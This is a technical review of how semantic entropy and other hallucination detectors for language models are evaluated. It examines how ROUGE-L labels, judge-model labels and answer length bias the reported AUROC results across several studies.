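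Santilli and colleagues warn of a related problem when the same language model grades the answers and helps compute the uncertainty, although they expect the effect to be small because judges make few errors. The *Nature* experiments come close to this situation because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which grouped and graded the answers, have the same developer. If both models are too strict about the same kinds of phrasing, answers phrased in those ways will have high entropy and also be marked wrong, whatever their length.

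## What happens to semantic entropy when ROUGE labels are replaced

If length-biased labels inflate semantic entropy's AUROC, the AUROC should fall when better labels replace them and nothing else changes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this by grading the same answers with ROUGE-L and with a judge model, then comparing how well several detectors predicted each set of labels. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell much less than that of most rivals, and in some cases it rose. However, the share of answers that each method marked incorrect shows that ROUGE-L's mistakes favoured semantic entropy by more than the change in AUROC suggests.

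### The regrading experiment

Two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 4,150 from SQuAD (without the passages) and 3,842 from TriviaQA. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question and an instruction to answer "as briefly as possible". The few-shot prompt also included five sample questions with answers of one or two words.

The ROUGE-L rule marked an answer correct if its F1 score was at least 0.3. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the question, the reference and the answer, and classified the answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as incorrect. The table shows the zero-shot results for semantic entropy and the share of answers each method marked correct.

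| Model and question set | Correct by ROUGE-L | Correct by judge | AUROC with ROUGE-L | AUROC with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 24.2% | 43.2% | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 20.2% | 25.0% | 0.707 | 0.705 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 58.8% | 71.1% | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 7.8% | 39.0% | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 5.8% | 25.3% | 0.784 | 0.701 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 29.0% | 64.8% | 0.726 | 0.707 |

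Semantic entropy's average AUROC over the six cases falls from 0.767 to 0.736 when the judge's labels replace ROUGE-L's. Most of the drop comes from Mistral on NQ-Open and SQuAD, where ROUGE-L marked fewer than one answer in twelve as correct. In the few-shot condition, the mean AUROC rises from 0.742 to 0.773 for Llama and falls from 0.750 to 0.732 for Mistral, so the average across the two models rises slightly.

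The two labels differ more for Mistral than for Llama on every question set, with and without examples. In all six comparisons, semantic entropy's performance also changes less favorably for Mistral than for Llama when the ROUGE-L labels are replaced. We would expect this if ROUGE-L's rejection of correct answers caused the inflation.

The ROUGE-L and judge labels agree more often when the prompt includes examples, because the examples teach the model to answer in the format of the references. Of the Mistral answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong, the judge also marked 63% wrong without examples and 74% with them, averaged over the three question sets. The researchers point out that some of the apparent improvement from examples may therefore come from better formatting rather than better knowledge.

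### How the other detectors fared

The next table gives the zero-shot means for all six detectors. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across sampled answers, while eRank and LogDet measure how much they vary within a single answer.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
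| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Eigenscore and eRank, which both rise steeply with answer length, lose 0.08 to 0.16 in AUROC. Perplexity loses 0.17 for Mistral but nothing for Llama. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy has the highest AUROC of the six detectors in every zero-shot case. With ROUGE-L, other detectors outrank it in every zero-shot case except Llama on TriviaQA, and it comes fifth for Mistral on TriviaQA. In the few-shot condition, switching from ROUGE-L to the judge's labels moves it from third to second for Llama, behind perplexity, and from fifth to first for Mistral.

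The paper's most quoted figure, a 45.9% drop for perplexity, overstates the effect. Perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open falls from 0.852 to 0.584, a loss of 0.268. The researchers divided this loss by the new value, but a percentage drop is normally calculated from the old value, which gives 31%. Another table in the paper divides by the old value, so the same change in semantic entropy's mean for Mistral appears as 9.7% in one place and 8.9% in the other. Since chance is 0.5, it is more useful to compare how much of its lead over chance each detector loses. On NQ-Open with Mistral, perplexity loses 76% of its lead and semantic entropy loses 32%.

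The drops in PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, are even larger but hard to interpret, because a random score has a PR-AUC equal to the share of answers marked wrong. For Mistral on NQ-Open, that share falls from 92% with ROUGE-L to 61% with the judge, so even a random score would lose about 0.31.

ROUGE-L may also have reversed the direction of perplexity's predictions. Santilli and colleagues found that perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer, so it seems to predict ROUGE-L labels backwards. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral's perplexity also falls with length, yet its AUROC with ROUGE-L on NQ-Open is a high 0.852. Of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full tables, twelve are between 0.50 and 0.52 and none is below 0.50, although detectors this close to chance should sometimes fall below it. The researchers would get this pattern if they reversed every score that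 gave an AUROC below 0.50. Perplexity's AUROC with ROUGE-L before the reversal would then be 0.148, and the label would have reversed its predictions rather than inflated its performance.

A reversal is much less likely for semantic entropy, whose AUROC is never below 0.68 in these tables. A reversal would mean that the models' samples agreed most when the answers were wrong. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) does report this for four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). But that benchmark has only 600 answers and five samples per question, and the hallucination rate varies 37-fold across its three subject areas, so the reversal could reflect differences between subjects.

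### Why a small change can still involve a large bias

ROUGE-L's mistakes helped semantic entropy more than its small losses suggest. If the mistakes had been unrelated to semantic entropy, they would have pulled its AUROC towards 0.5, and switching to a better label would have raised it. Instead, its AUROC fell in five of the six zero-shot cases, so the mistakes must have raised it by more than random mistakes would have lowered it.

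The formula for unrelated mistakes that Santilli and colleagues derived gives a rough idea of how much. For Mistral on NQ-Open, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.729 with the judge's labels, which we can provisionally treat as the truth. ROUGE-L marked 92.2% of the answers wrong and the judge marked 61.0% wrong. So at most 61.0/92.2, or 66%, of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong really were wrong, which means that TNR is at most 0.66. TPR is at most 1, so the factor TPR + TNR − 1 is also at most 0.66. If ROUGE-L's mistakes had been unrelated to semantic entropy, then

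AUROC with ROUGE-L ≤ 0.5 + (0.729 − 0.5) × 0.66 = 0.65.

The actual value was 0.836. Even a detector that predicted the judge's labels perfectly could have reached only 0.83 if ROUGE-L's mistakes had been unrelated to the detector's score.

The same calculation gives Mistral a ceiling of 0.66 on SQuAD and 0.60 on TriviaQA, compared with actual values of 0.784 and 0.726. For Llama, the ceilings are 0.68 on NQ-Open, 0.69 on SQuAD and 0.73 on TriviaQA, compared with actual values of 0.778, 0.707 and 0.769. Semantic entropy exceeds the ceiling in all six cases, even for Llama on TriviaQA, where its AUROC rose when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. The margin is very small for Llama on SQuAD. In the few-shot condition, semantic entropy exceeds the ceiling by 0.05 to 0.08 for Mistral and by at most 0.01 for Llama.

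ROUGE-L therefore seems to mark correct answers wrong more often when their semantic entropy is high. This is mutual bias, but the calculation doesn't show that length is the shared cause. Plausibly, a model answers in one or two words mainly when it is sure. The few correct answers short enough for ROUGE-L to accept would then also be the model's most confident ones, on which the samples agree. Semantic entropy could identify these easily even if length had no effect on how the method groups answers.

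How much the choice of label affects published results depends largely on which label each study used. Ielanskyi and colleagues list the labels in 14 evaluations of uncertainty measures from 2020 to 2025. Five used ROUGE and five used a judge model, in some cases alongside other labels. The 2023 paper on semantic entropy used ROUGE, but its graded answers were so short that the large biases seen with Mistral probably don't apply to it. The *Nature* paper used a judge model. Semantic entropy keeps most of its predictive success when judge labels replace ROUGE. In the regrading experiment, with judge labels and no examples, its AUROC ranges from 0.701 to 0.832, around or somewhat below the *Nature* average of 0.790.

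### What repeating an answer does to the label

*The Illusion of Progress* also tests the effect of repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no information, so it should not change whether an answer is correct, but the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels rose steadily.

| Question set | Original answers | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
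| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The F1 formula explains why the labels change. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris", repeating the answer four more times makes it five words long. Its F1 is then 2/(5 + 1), or 0.33, which still passes. The answer "Paris, France" grows to ten words and fails with an F1 of 2/11, or 0.18. After four repetitions, an answer that contains a one- or two-word reference passes only if it has no other words. The label is then little more than a test of length, so any detector that tracks length will look better.

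The paper doesn't name the detector behind these numbers. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's zero-shot values to three decimals, but the SQuAD value doesn't match perplexity's 0.516. None of the starting values match semantic entropy's, which were 0.836, 0.784 and 0.726 without examples and 0.772, 0.737 and 0.741 with them. The experiment shows how easily length can determine a ROUGE-L label, but it is not evidence that repetition would raise semantic entropy's AUROC to 0.96.

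### How far to trust the judge

To compare both labels with human judgement, the researchers took 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions and had three people mark each one. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.799. The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.723 and ROUGE-L's was 0.142. (The paper doesn't say which measure of agreement the last two figures use, but they fit Cohen's kappa.)

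The other figures in the paper imply that 70 of the 200 answers were wrong, and that the judge and ROUGE-L each marked 67 of those wrong. Of the 130 correct answers, the judge marked 24 wrong and ROUGE-L marked 100 wrong. One passage in the paper concludes that ROUGE "fails to capture many critical errors", but in these results ROUGE-L missed only 3 errors, and its main problem was marking correct answers wrong.

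The researchers deliberately built the sample around cases where the two labels conflict, which are less common in ordinary data, so 0.142 probably understates how well ROUGE-L agrees with people in general. The sample may also understate the judge's agreement with people, since answers on which both labels agree are likely to be easier to mark. Santilli and colleagues, who did not select for conflicts, found an agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 for a different judge.

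The judge's mistakes could also distort the measured AUROC of semantic entropy. In this sample, 106 of the 109 answers it marked correct were correct, and 67 of the 91 it marked wrong were wrong. If its mistakes were unrelated to semantic entropy, they would shrink the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by a factor equal to the sum of these two proportions minus 1, which is 0.71. If the judge were also this unreliable on all of NQ-Open, the measured AUROC of 0.729 for Mistral would correspond to a true value of about 0.82. The real correction is probably smaller because the sample contains so many difficult cases. If the judge tends to reject correct answers whose entropy is high, the true value could be lower than the measured one.

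The researchers also compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of GPT-4.1, a larger model. The two models agreed at a kappa of 0.854 to 0.939 on the three question sets. Agreement was only 0.714 on a fourth set, TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and they dropped that set from the study. The high agreement on the other three sets shows that the labels there don't depend much on which of the two models does the grading, but both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

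Other automatic scores are no substitute for a judge. The researchers compared ROUGE with BERTScore, BLEU (which counts shared word sequences), SummaC (which uses entailment) and UniEval (a trained evaluator). When the prompt contained no examples, the raw ROUGE score separated the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected better than the other four did, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral.

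The regraded labels also count refusals as wrong, which is another weakness. A model that writes "I don't have enough information to answer this question" has not made a false statement, so it has not hallucinated in the usual sense. Refusals can also have almost any semantic entropy. It is 0 if the model refuses all ten times, but high if the model refuses five times and gives five different guesses.

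Mistral's refusals in the zero-shot condition were too rare to matter much, but Llama's in the few-shot condition made up 27% of its wrong answers on both NQ-Open and SQuAD. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so semantic entropy's 0.730 on NQ-Open for Llama combines its performance on refusals with its performance on false statements. The paper doesn't report the two separately. If semantic entropy detected refusals no better than chance, its AUROC for false statements alone would be 0.82. If it detected refusals with an AUROC of 0.9, its AUROC for false statements would be 0.67.

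### Several judges, or no judge at all

A judge model also adds random variation, because its verdict can change with the prompt, the choice of model or a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured this variation by having different judges grade the same answers and calculating an AUROC for each judge. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04 in the worst case, so a different judge could easily change a result by several hundredths. Of the six zero-shot changes in semantic entropy's AUROC, only the drops for Mistral on NQ-Open and SQuAD are larger than 0.08, or two such standard deviations.

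As a remedy, they propose using several judge models with different prompts, calculating the AUROC for each set of labels and averaging the results. Four judges roughly halve the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little benefit. The method is cheap because a judge only has to write "yes" or "no", and all the grading in their study cost about $40. They also suggest using disagreement among the judges to find and remove questions with faulty or ambiguous references.

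Averaging reduces the variation between judges, but it can't remove a bias that all of them share. This happened when the researchers tested judges on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with strict constraints that a program can check exactly. The judges mostly failed to rank the uncertainty measures in the same order as the exact check. Only the largest judges came close, and only after the researchers had changed the prompt to present the reference as an example. Each task has many valid solutions, so a judge that asks whether an answer means the same as the reference will reject most of them. The "bridge in Paris" question would cause the same problem.

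Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need no judge. Programs can check constrained writing exactly and can check code by running it. Other tests need no correctness labels. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for questions that have no answer than for ordinary ones. In another, researchers shuffle more and more of the words in a passage and check whether the model's uncertainty about a question on that passage rises.

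No uncertainty measure was best across all these tests, and simple measures were often competitive with complex ones, especially outside question answering. The researchers also conclude that length normalisation hurts performance in practically every setting except the shuffling test. This is hard to reconcile with their question-answering results, in which length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three far more often than the version without normalisation. Even with better labels, a good result for one version of semantic entropy on trivia questions may not carry over to another version or task.

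## Whether answer length alone predicts errors as well

Judge models remove most of the length bias from correctness labels, but length could still predict errors because wrong answers are often longer. For one set of Mistral's few-shot answers, *The Illusion of Progress* reports a median length of 16 for answers the judge accepted and 46 for answers it rejected, apparently in characters, though the paper gives no unit. If length alone predicted errors as well as semantic entropy does, semantic entropy's AUROC would be weak evidence that it measures a model's uncertainty.

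With judge labels, answer length predicts errors nearly as well as semantic entropy in that paper, but rarely matches it. Even if their AUROCs were equal, the two scores could detect different errors.

### Three length baselines

The researchers turned length into an error predictor in three ways:

- the length of the one answer being graded
- the mean length of the ten sampled answers
- the standard deviation of the ten lengths.

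Only the length of the graded answer is a simple measure. The mean and standard deviation of length use the same ten samples as semantic entropy, and the standard deviation also roughly measures disagreement among them. If a model answers "Canberra" five times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" twice, the standard deviation is 1.1 characters. If it answers "Canberra" ten times, both the standard deviation and the semantic entropy are 0.

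The two scores can also differ. A model that alternates between "Sydney" and "Darwin" has a standard deviation in length of 0, since both names have six letters, but a high semantic entropy. A model that alternates between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" has a high standard deviation but a low semantic entropy. Still, if the standard deviation predicts errors well, that may be partly because it reflects disagreement among samples, which semantic entropy is meant to capture.

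### How close length comes

The table gives the AUROCs computed from the judge's labels, with five examples in the prompt. The last column is the best length baseline's AUROC minus semantic entropy's.

| Model and question set | One answer | Mean length | Standard deviation | Semantic entropy | Best length minus semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.686 | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.730 | 0 |
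| Llama, SQuAD | 0.687 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.741 | −0.020 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.640 | 0.716 | 0.806 | 0.849 | −0.043 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.664 | 0.683 | 0.577 | 0.734 | −0.051 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.589 | 0.698 | +0.007 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.765 | −0.015 |

Length predicts errors better than semantic entropy in one case, equally well in one and less well in four. The paper's claim that simple length heuristics can match or exceed semantic entropy therefore rests on two of the six cases. In the zero-shot results, which appear only in an appendix, the best length baseline trails semantic entropy in all six cases, by 0.034 to 0.088.

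The last column also overstates how well length predicts errors, because it picks the best of three baselines after the results are known. The standard deviation is the best baseline for Llama on two of the three question sets, but the worst for Mistral on all three. Anyone using length in practice would have to choose a baseline in advance. Mean length is the best single choice. It still has the win and the tie against semantic entropy, but it scores 0.133 lower for Llama on TriviaQA. The length of the graded answer does worse than semantic entropy in all twelve cases, with and without examples.

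The one win, a lead of 0.007 in AUROC for Mistral on SQuAD, is also too small to mean much. The researchers report a single run, and by the usual approximation, each AUROC has a sampling error of about 0.009. For comparison, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04 for semantic entropy's AUROC when Falcon-7B answers the five question sets of the *Nature* study.

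*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) accounts for sampling error by simulating matches between methods. For each match, it draws one AUROC per method from the range of values the data allow, and the higher one wins. With a sampling error of 0.009, mean length would win about 70% of matches against semantic entropy for Mistral on SQuAD. The losses of 0.043 and 0.051 are much too large to be this kind of sampling error.

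In *The Illusion of Progress*, the best length baseline has a higher PR-AUC than semantic entropy in five of the six few-shot cases, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the AUROCs. For Llama on TriviaQA, eRank has a PR-AUC of 0.737 and semantic entropy has 0.506, although semantic entropy has the higher AUROC (0.849 compared with 0.638). Only 31% of the answers there were wrong, so a score with eRank's AUROC should have a much lower PR-AUC. The discrepancy may arise because the calculation treated correct answers as the target for some scores and wrong answers for others.

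Length clearly beats semantic entropy when ROUGE-L is used to label answers as correct or incorrect. The best length baseline has the higher AUROC in eleven of the twelve cases, by up to 0.203, and the length of a single Mistral answer reaches 0.934 on NQ-Open. With the judge's labels, the best length baseline wins only one of the twelve cases, so most of length's apparent strength came from the ROUGE-L labels.

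### Why another study ranked length last

In the benchmark by Santilli and colleagues, answer length ranked last at predicting errors when judge models graded the answers. They tested only the length of the one graded answer, in tokens and in characters. This doesn't contradict the other study, which also found that semantic entropy predicts errors better than the length of that one answer.

Results still differ on how poorly answer length predicts errors. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a mean AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 for the length of a single answer against the judge's labels, depending on the model and prompt. For Mistral, length beats perplexity both with and without examples in the prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues' result falls in between, since answer length ranked in the top three nearly a third of the time under their judges.

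The difference is most likely due to the prompts. Santilli and colleagues asked for a complete sentence even when one word would answer the question, so length depends mostly on how long the names are and how the model phrases the sentence. The other study asked only for brevity, which allows a model to add an explanation or hedge to a one-word answer when it is uncertain.

If this explanation is right, length should predict errors only where it is free to vary, and some evidence from other tasks supports this. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Response length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 overall, but with only 0.449 on targeted questions, where the answers were short and similar in length. (A long report also contains more claims, so it has more chances to include a false one. This may make length more useful there than in trivia.)

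The examples in the prompt may have a similar effect. They show the model that one or two words are enough, so a long answer becomes a clearer sign of an error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, adding examples raised the AUROC of mean length from 0.680 to 0.721 for Llama and from 0.645 to 0.713 for Mistral. The examples also changed how often the models were right and how often they refused to answer, so this isn't a clean test.

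Refusals could be another reason, because the judge counted them as errors and they are much longer than a one-word answer. They made up 27% of Llama's wrong few-shot answers on NQ-Open. If every refusal were longer than every correct answer, the length of one answer would have an AUROC of only 0.57 for the remaining errors, compared with 0.686 for all errors. A judge would also reject refusals in the study by Santilli and colleagues, but a refusal is not much longer than a complete sentence, so refusals would do less to make length predict errors there.

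Refusals can't be the whole explanation. On TriviaQA with examples, only 11 of Mistral's roughly 1,160 wrong answers were refusals, yet the length of one answer had its highest AUROC with the judge's labels there, 0.729. Length must therefore have separated false statements from correct answers in that setting.

The choice of models probably matters less, since both studies included the same version of Mistral 7B. The question sets differ more, because Santilli and colleagues gave the models the passages that go with the SQuAD questions and added SimpleQA. A researcher could separate these explanations by putting the same questions to the same model with both instructions, removing the refusals and comparing length's AUROC under one judge.

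### Why equal AUROCs don't show equal information

For Llama on NQ-Open, mean length and semantic entropy both have an AUROC of 0.730. Two scores can have the same AUROC while ranking different pairs of answers correctly, so this result does not show that semantic entropy only measures length.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each score is normally distributed among the wrong answers and among the right ones, with the same standard deviation in both groups, and the two means are d standard deviations apart. The difference between the scores of a random wrong answer and a random right one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

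AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to d = 0.87.

Now add the two scores together, and let ρ be the correlation between them within each group, the same for wrong answers as for right ones. The sum separates the groups by

d × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

If the scores are uncorrelated within each group (ρ = 0), the separation rises to 1.23 and the combined AUROC to 0.81. If they are redundant (ρ = 1), the combined AUROC stays at 0.73. The separate AUROCs are 0.73 in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in.

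The correlation between semantic entropy and answer length is a clue to whether length alone predicts errors as well. In *The Illusion of Progress*, this correlation is 0.436 for Llama and 0.631 for Mistral, so a linear fit on length would account for 19% of the variation in semantic entropy for Llama and 40% for Mistral. The two scores overlap substantially but are far from redundant. Eigenscore correlates more strongly with length, at 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral.

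Some of the overlap arises only because both scores are higher for wrong answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) corrects for this when measuring a different score, the model's confidence at the first token of its answer. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the correlation between this confidence and answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 across three models. Removing the effect of correctness from both variables weakened it to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, the correlation for two of the models shrank only from about −0.24 to −0.18, so some dependence on length remained.

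Applying the same correction to semantic entropy would require the original data, but the normal model gives a rough estimate. For Llama on NQ-Open, where 29% of the answers were correct, correctness alone would produce a correlation of about 0.13. A total correlation of 0.436 then implies that ρ is about 0.35, and combining the scores would raise the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.77. For Mistral on SQuAD, ρ would be about 0.60, and the AUROC would rise from 0.70 to 0.72.

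These estimates could be too optimistic. Real answer lengths are skewed rather than normally distributed, and the published correlations may be for the length of one answer, while the baseline that performs about as well as semantic entropy uses the mean length of ten. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of groups, which suggests that mean length could be more closely related to semantic entropy than the length of one answer is. If the correlation were that high among right answers and among wrong answers, combining mean length with semantic entropy would add only about 0.01.

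### Testing semantic entropy at equal length

A direct test would measure semantic entropy's incremental value over length. A researcher could fit one model that predicts errors from length alone and another that also uses semantic entropy:

log(p/(1 − p)) = f(length) + b × SE,

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong and f is a flexible curve, since errors may not rise steadily with length. The incremental value is the gain in AUROC on questions that neither model was fitted to. It would be best to include all three length baselines, so that semantic entropy gets no credit for information that the mean or standard deviation of the lengths already contains.

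Neither *The Illusion of Progress* nor the paper by Santilli and colleagues includes this test. The project behind the first paper already produced the necessary data, with a judge's label, the lengths and the semantic entropy for about 46,000 answers across both models and prompts.

Another way to run the test is to compare only answers of similar length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) did this in *U-Space* with Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Magistral Small, three reasoning models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: TriviaQA, Omni-MATH (olympiad problems), and MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA (both academic questions).

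For each model and benchmark, the researchers sorted the outputs by token count into ten bins of equal size. They calculated an AUROC within each bin and averaged the results. A score that works only because wrong outputs are longer should fall to about 0.5. The table shows the averages over all models and benchmarks.

| Error predictor | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
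| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |

When all answers are compared together, length appears to predict errors slightly better than semantic entropy. When answers are binned by length and compared only within each bin, length falls almost to chance, as it should if the bins are narrow enough, while semantic entropy keeps about 90% of its lead over chance. Length and semantic entropy therefore detect largely different errors, despite having nearly the same overall AUROC. TokUR, which measures how much the model's predictions change when its weights are slightly altered, depends much more on length than semantic entropy does and loses about half its lead.

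This is the best evidence so far that semantic entropy doesn't predict correct answers merely by tracking length. The result held for each of the three models, with AUROCs of 0.658, 0.686 and 0.635 among answers of similar length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about uncertainty measures in general. On the one dataset where response length varied a lot, one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, but length didn't explain the performance of all the measures.

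The result from Braun and colleagues may not fully apply to the short answers in the standard test. Most of the tokens they counted belong to the reasoning, but semantic entropy groups only the final answers, so long reasoning can't split a group the way a long answer can. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are also multiple-choice, which leaves few ways to word the same answer differently. Semantic entropy and length could therefore overlap more when Llama or Mistral answers a trivia question in free text, as the correlation of 0.631 for Mistral suggests.

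The experiment also casts doubt on the value of grouping answers by meaning. Among answers of similar length, semantic entropy beats mean token entropy by only 0.001, although it needs ten sampled answers and mean token entropy needs one. So whatever semantic entropy adds to length as a predictor may also be available from the model's token probabilities, without comparing meanings.

Controlling for length can also remove part of what semantic entropy is supposed to measure. If a model writes more because it is uncertain, comparing only answers of similar length discards some of that uncertainty, and the 0.660 would understate what semantic entropy detects. The 0.660 could also overstate how well semantic entropy detects uncertainty about a particular answer, because two answers of the same length usually belong to different questions, and one question may be harder.

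## Whether longer answers cause errors, signal them or only look wrong

Whether controlling for length makes the test of semantic entropy fairer depends on why wrong answers are longer. A marking rule may reject long answers, a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer, and each extra claim may be another chance to make an error. All of these can happen in the same dataset.

### What controlling for length removes

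If a marking rule rejects long answers whether or not they are true, as ROUGE-L does, the link it creates between length and error is an artifact. Controlling for length removes that artifact, but switching to a judge model is a better remedy because it preserves any real link between length and error.

If a model writes more because it doesn't know the answer, length is a symptom of uncertainty. A model that knows the capital of Australia can write "Canberra", while one that doesn't might write "It could be Sydney or Melbourne, which are both large cities". An uncertainty measure should rise with length in this case, and controlling for length would remove real signal.

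An answer that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong. If each claim is true with probability π, independently of the others, an answer with k claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − π^k. With π = 0.95, this is 5% for one claim, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. Controlling for length therefore discards information that helps to predict errors. In this example, it discards no information about the model's uncertainty on each claim, because the model is equally sure of them all. Researchers should keep this effect if they want to catch wrong answers, but they have a reason to remove it if they want to know whether semantic entropy measures uncertainty.

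The effect of added claims also depends on how answers are labeled correct or incorrect. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* compares each answer with a short reference. If a model names the right person but gets a birth date wrong, this judge may well mark the answer correct. Extra claims should therefore matter less in the standard test than in long texts where researchers check every claim.

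### Models write more when they are unsure

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested 14 models on five sets of questions whose reference answers had at most three words. They asked for answers "as concisely as possible" and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. All the models wrote verbose responses on every question set. Some responses repeated the question or added details, and others listed several candidate answers, which raises the chance of including the right one.

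The researchers scored answers by word recall, which extra words can't lower, so a penalty on length can't explain why verbose answers scored worse. Verbose answers had lower recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set, with an average gap of 12 points. One model has identical figures on two question sets, probably by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also found that average uncertainty rose with response length in all four models they examined. They measured uncertainty by perplexity in three of the models and by disagreement among sampled answers in the fourth. They suggest that the link starts with the first token. When a model is uncertain, its probabilities are flatter, so an informative token stands out less and the model tends to choose a safer one, such as the start of a restatement of the question. A sentence usually can't end there, so the response gets longer. This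 explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on a few examples.

These comparisons are between different questions, so the verbose answers may be responses to harder questions. In that case, length would still help predict errors, but it might indicate little about the model's uncertainty beyond the question's difficulty.

### Longer texts contain less reliable claims

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of added claims more directly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, changing only the requested length. An automatic checker split each text into single claims and looked for support for each on Wikipedia, then in Google results. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 claims.

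As the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5% in the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions. Longer texts contain more claims, and each claim is slightly less likely to be supported.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies:

- **Early errors lead to later ones.** They altered a fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% when they left the sentence alone. An error made another error slightly more likely in the next claim, but not further on.
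- **A long preceding text makes the model less accurate.** They asked for a section on early life followed by 200 words on the person's career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words changed the accuracy of the second only from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **The model runs out of facts that it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics, depending on the pair.

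They conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts and fills the remaining space with less certain ones. The evidence is indirect, since they used the model's output to infer what it had learned, and it covers only GPT-4o. But it counts against a suggestion in *The Illusion of Progress* that wrong answers grow longer because one mistake leads to more.

On this account, asking for a longer text causes errors by pushing the model into claims it is less sure of. A good uncertainty measure should rise for those claims. The effect is also small. Accuracy fell by four points over 400 extra words, while answers in the standard test are often only a few words long.

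### What happens when the prompt sets the length

*The Illusion of Progress* tested a model on the same questions under four instructions. The paper doesn't name the model or the question set for this experiment, but the accuracy with the original prompt matches Mistral's few-shot result on TriviaQA. The last two columns give the lower and upper ends of the range containing the middle half of the answer lengths.

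| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean length, correct | Mean length, wrong | Middle half, correct | Middle half, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 0.697 | 29.5 | 65.7 | 9–36.5 | 21–89 |
| In few words | 0.698 | 28.7 | 60.3 | 10–37 | 20–84 |
| No instruction on length | 0.634 | 104.2 | 140.7 | 53–162 | 82–193 |
| In a detailed and comprehensive manner | 0.604 | 196.9 | 197.1 | 181–212 | 182–213 |

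Wrong answers are on average more than twice as long as correct ones under the brief prompt, but about the same length under the detailed prompt. The researchers give no AUROCs for this experiment, though elsewhere in the paper they report 0.729 for length under the brief prompt. The quartiles imply that length's AUROC is about 0.63 without an instruction on length and about 0.51 with the detailed prompt. Length therefore loses its predictive power when the prompt fixes how long answers are.

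That loss doesn't show why length predicted errors before, because a feature that hardly varies can't predict much. The error rates are better evidence. Under the brief prompt, the quartiles imply that answers of up to 21 characters were wrong at most 18% of the time, and answers of more than 46 characters at least 46% of the time. If length itself caused this difference, a prompt that makes nearly every answer longer than 46 characters should make at least 46% of them wrong. The detailed prompt made most answers about four times that long, yet only 39.6% were wrong. Most of the link between length and error under the brief prompt must therefore come from something else, such as uncertainty or the difficulty of the question.

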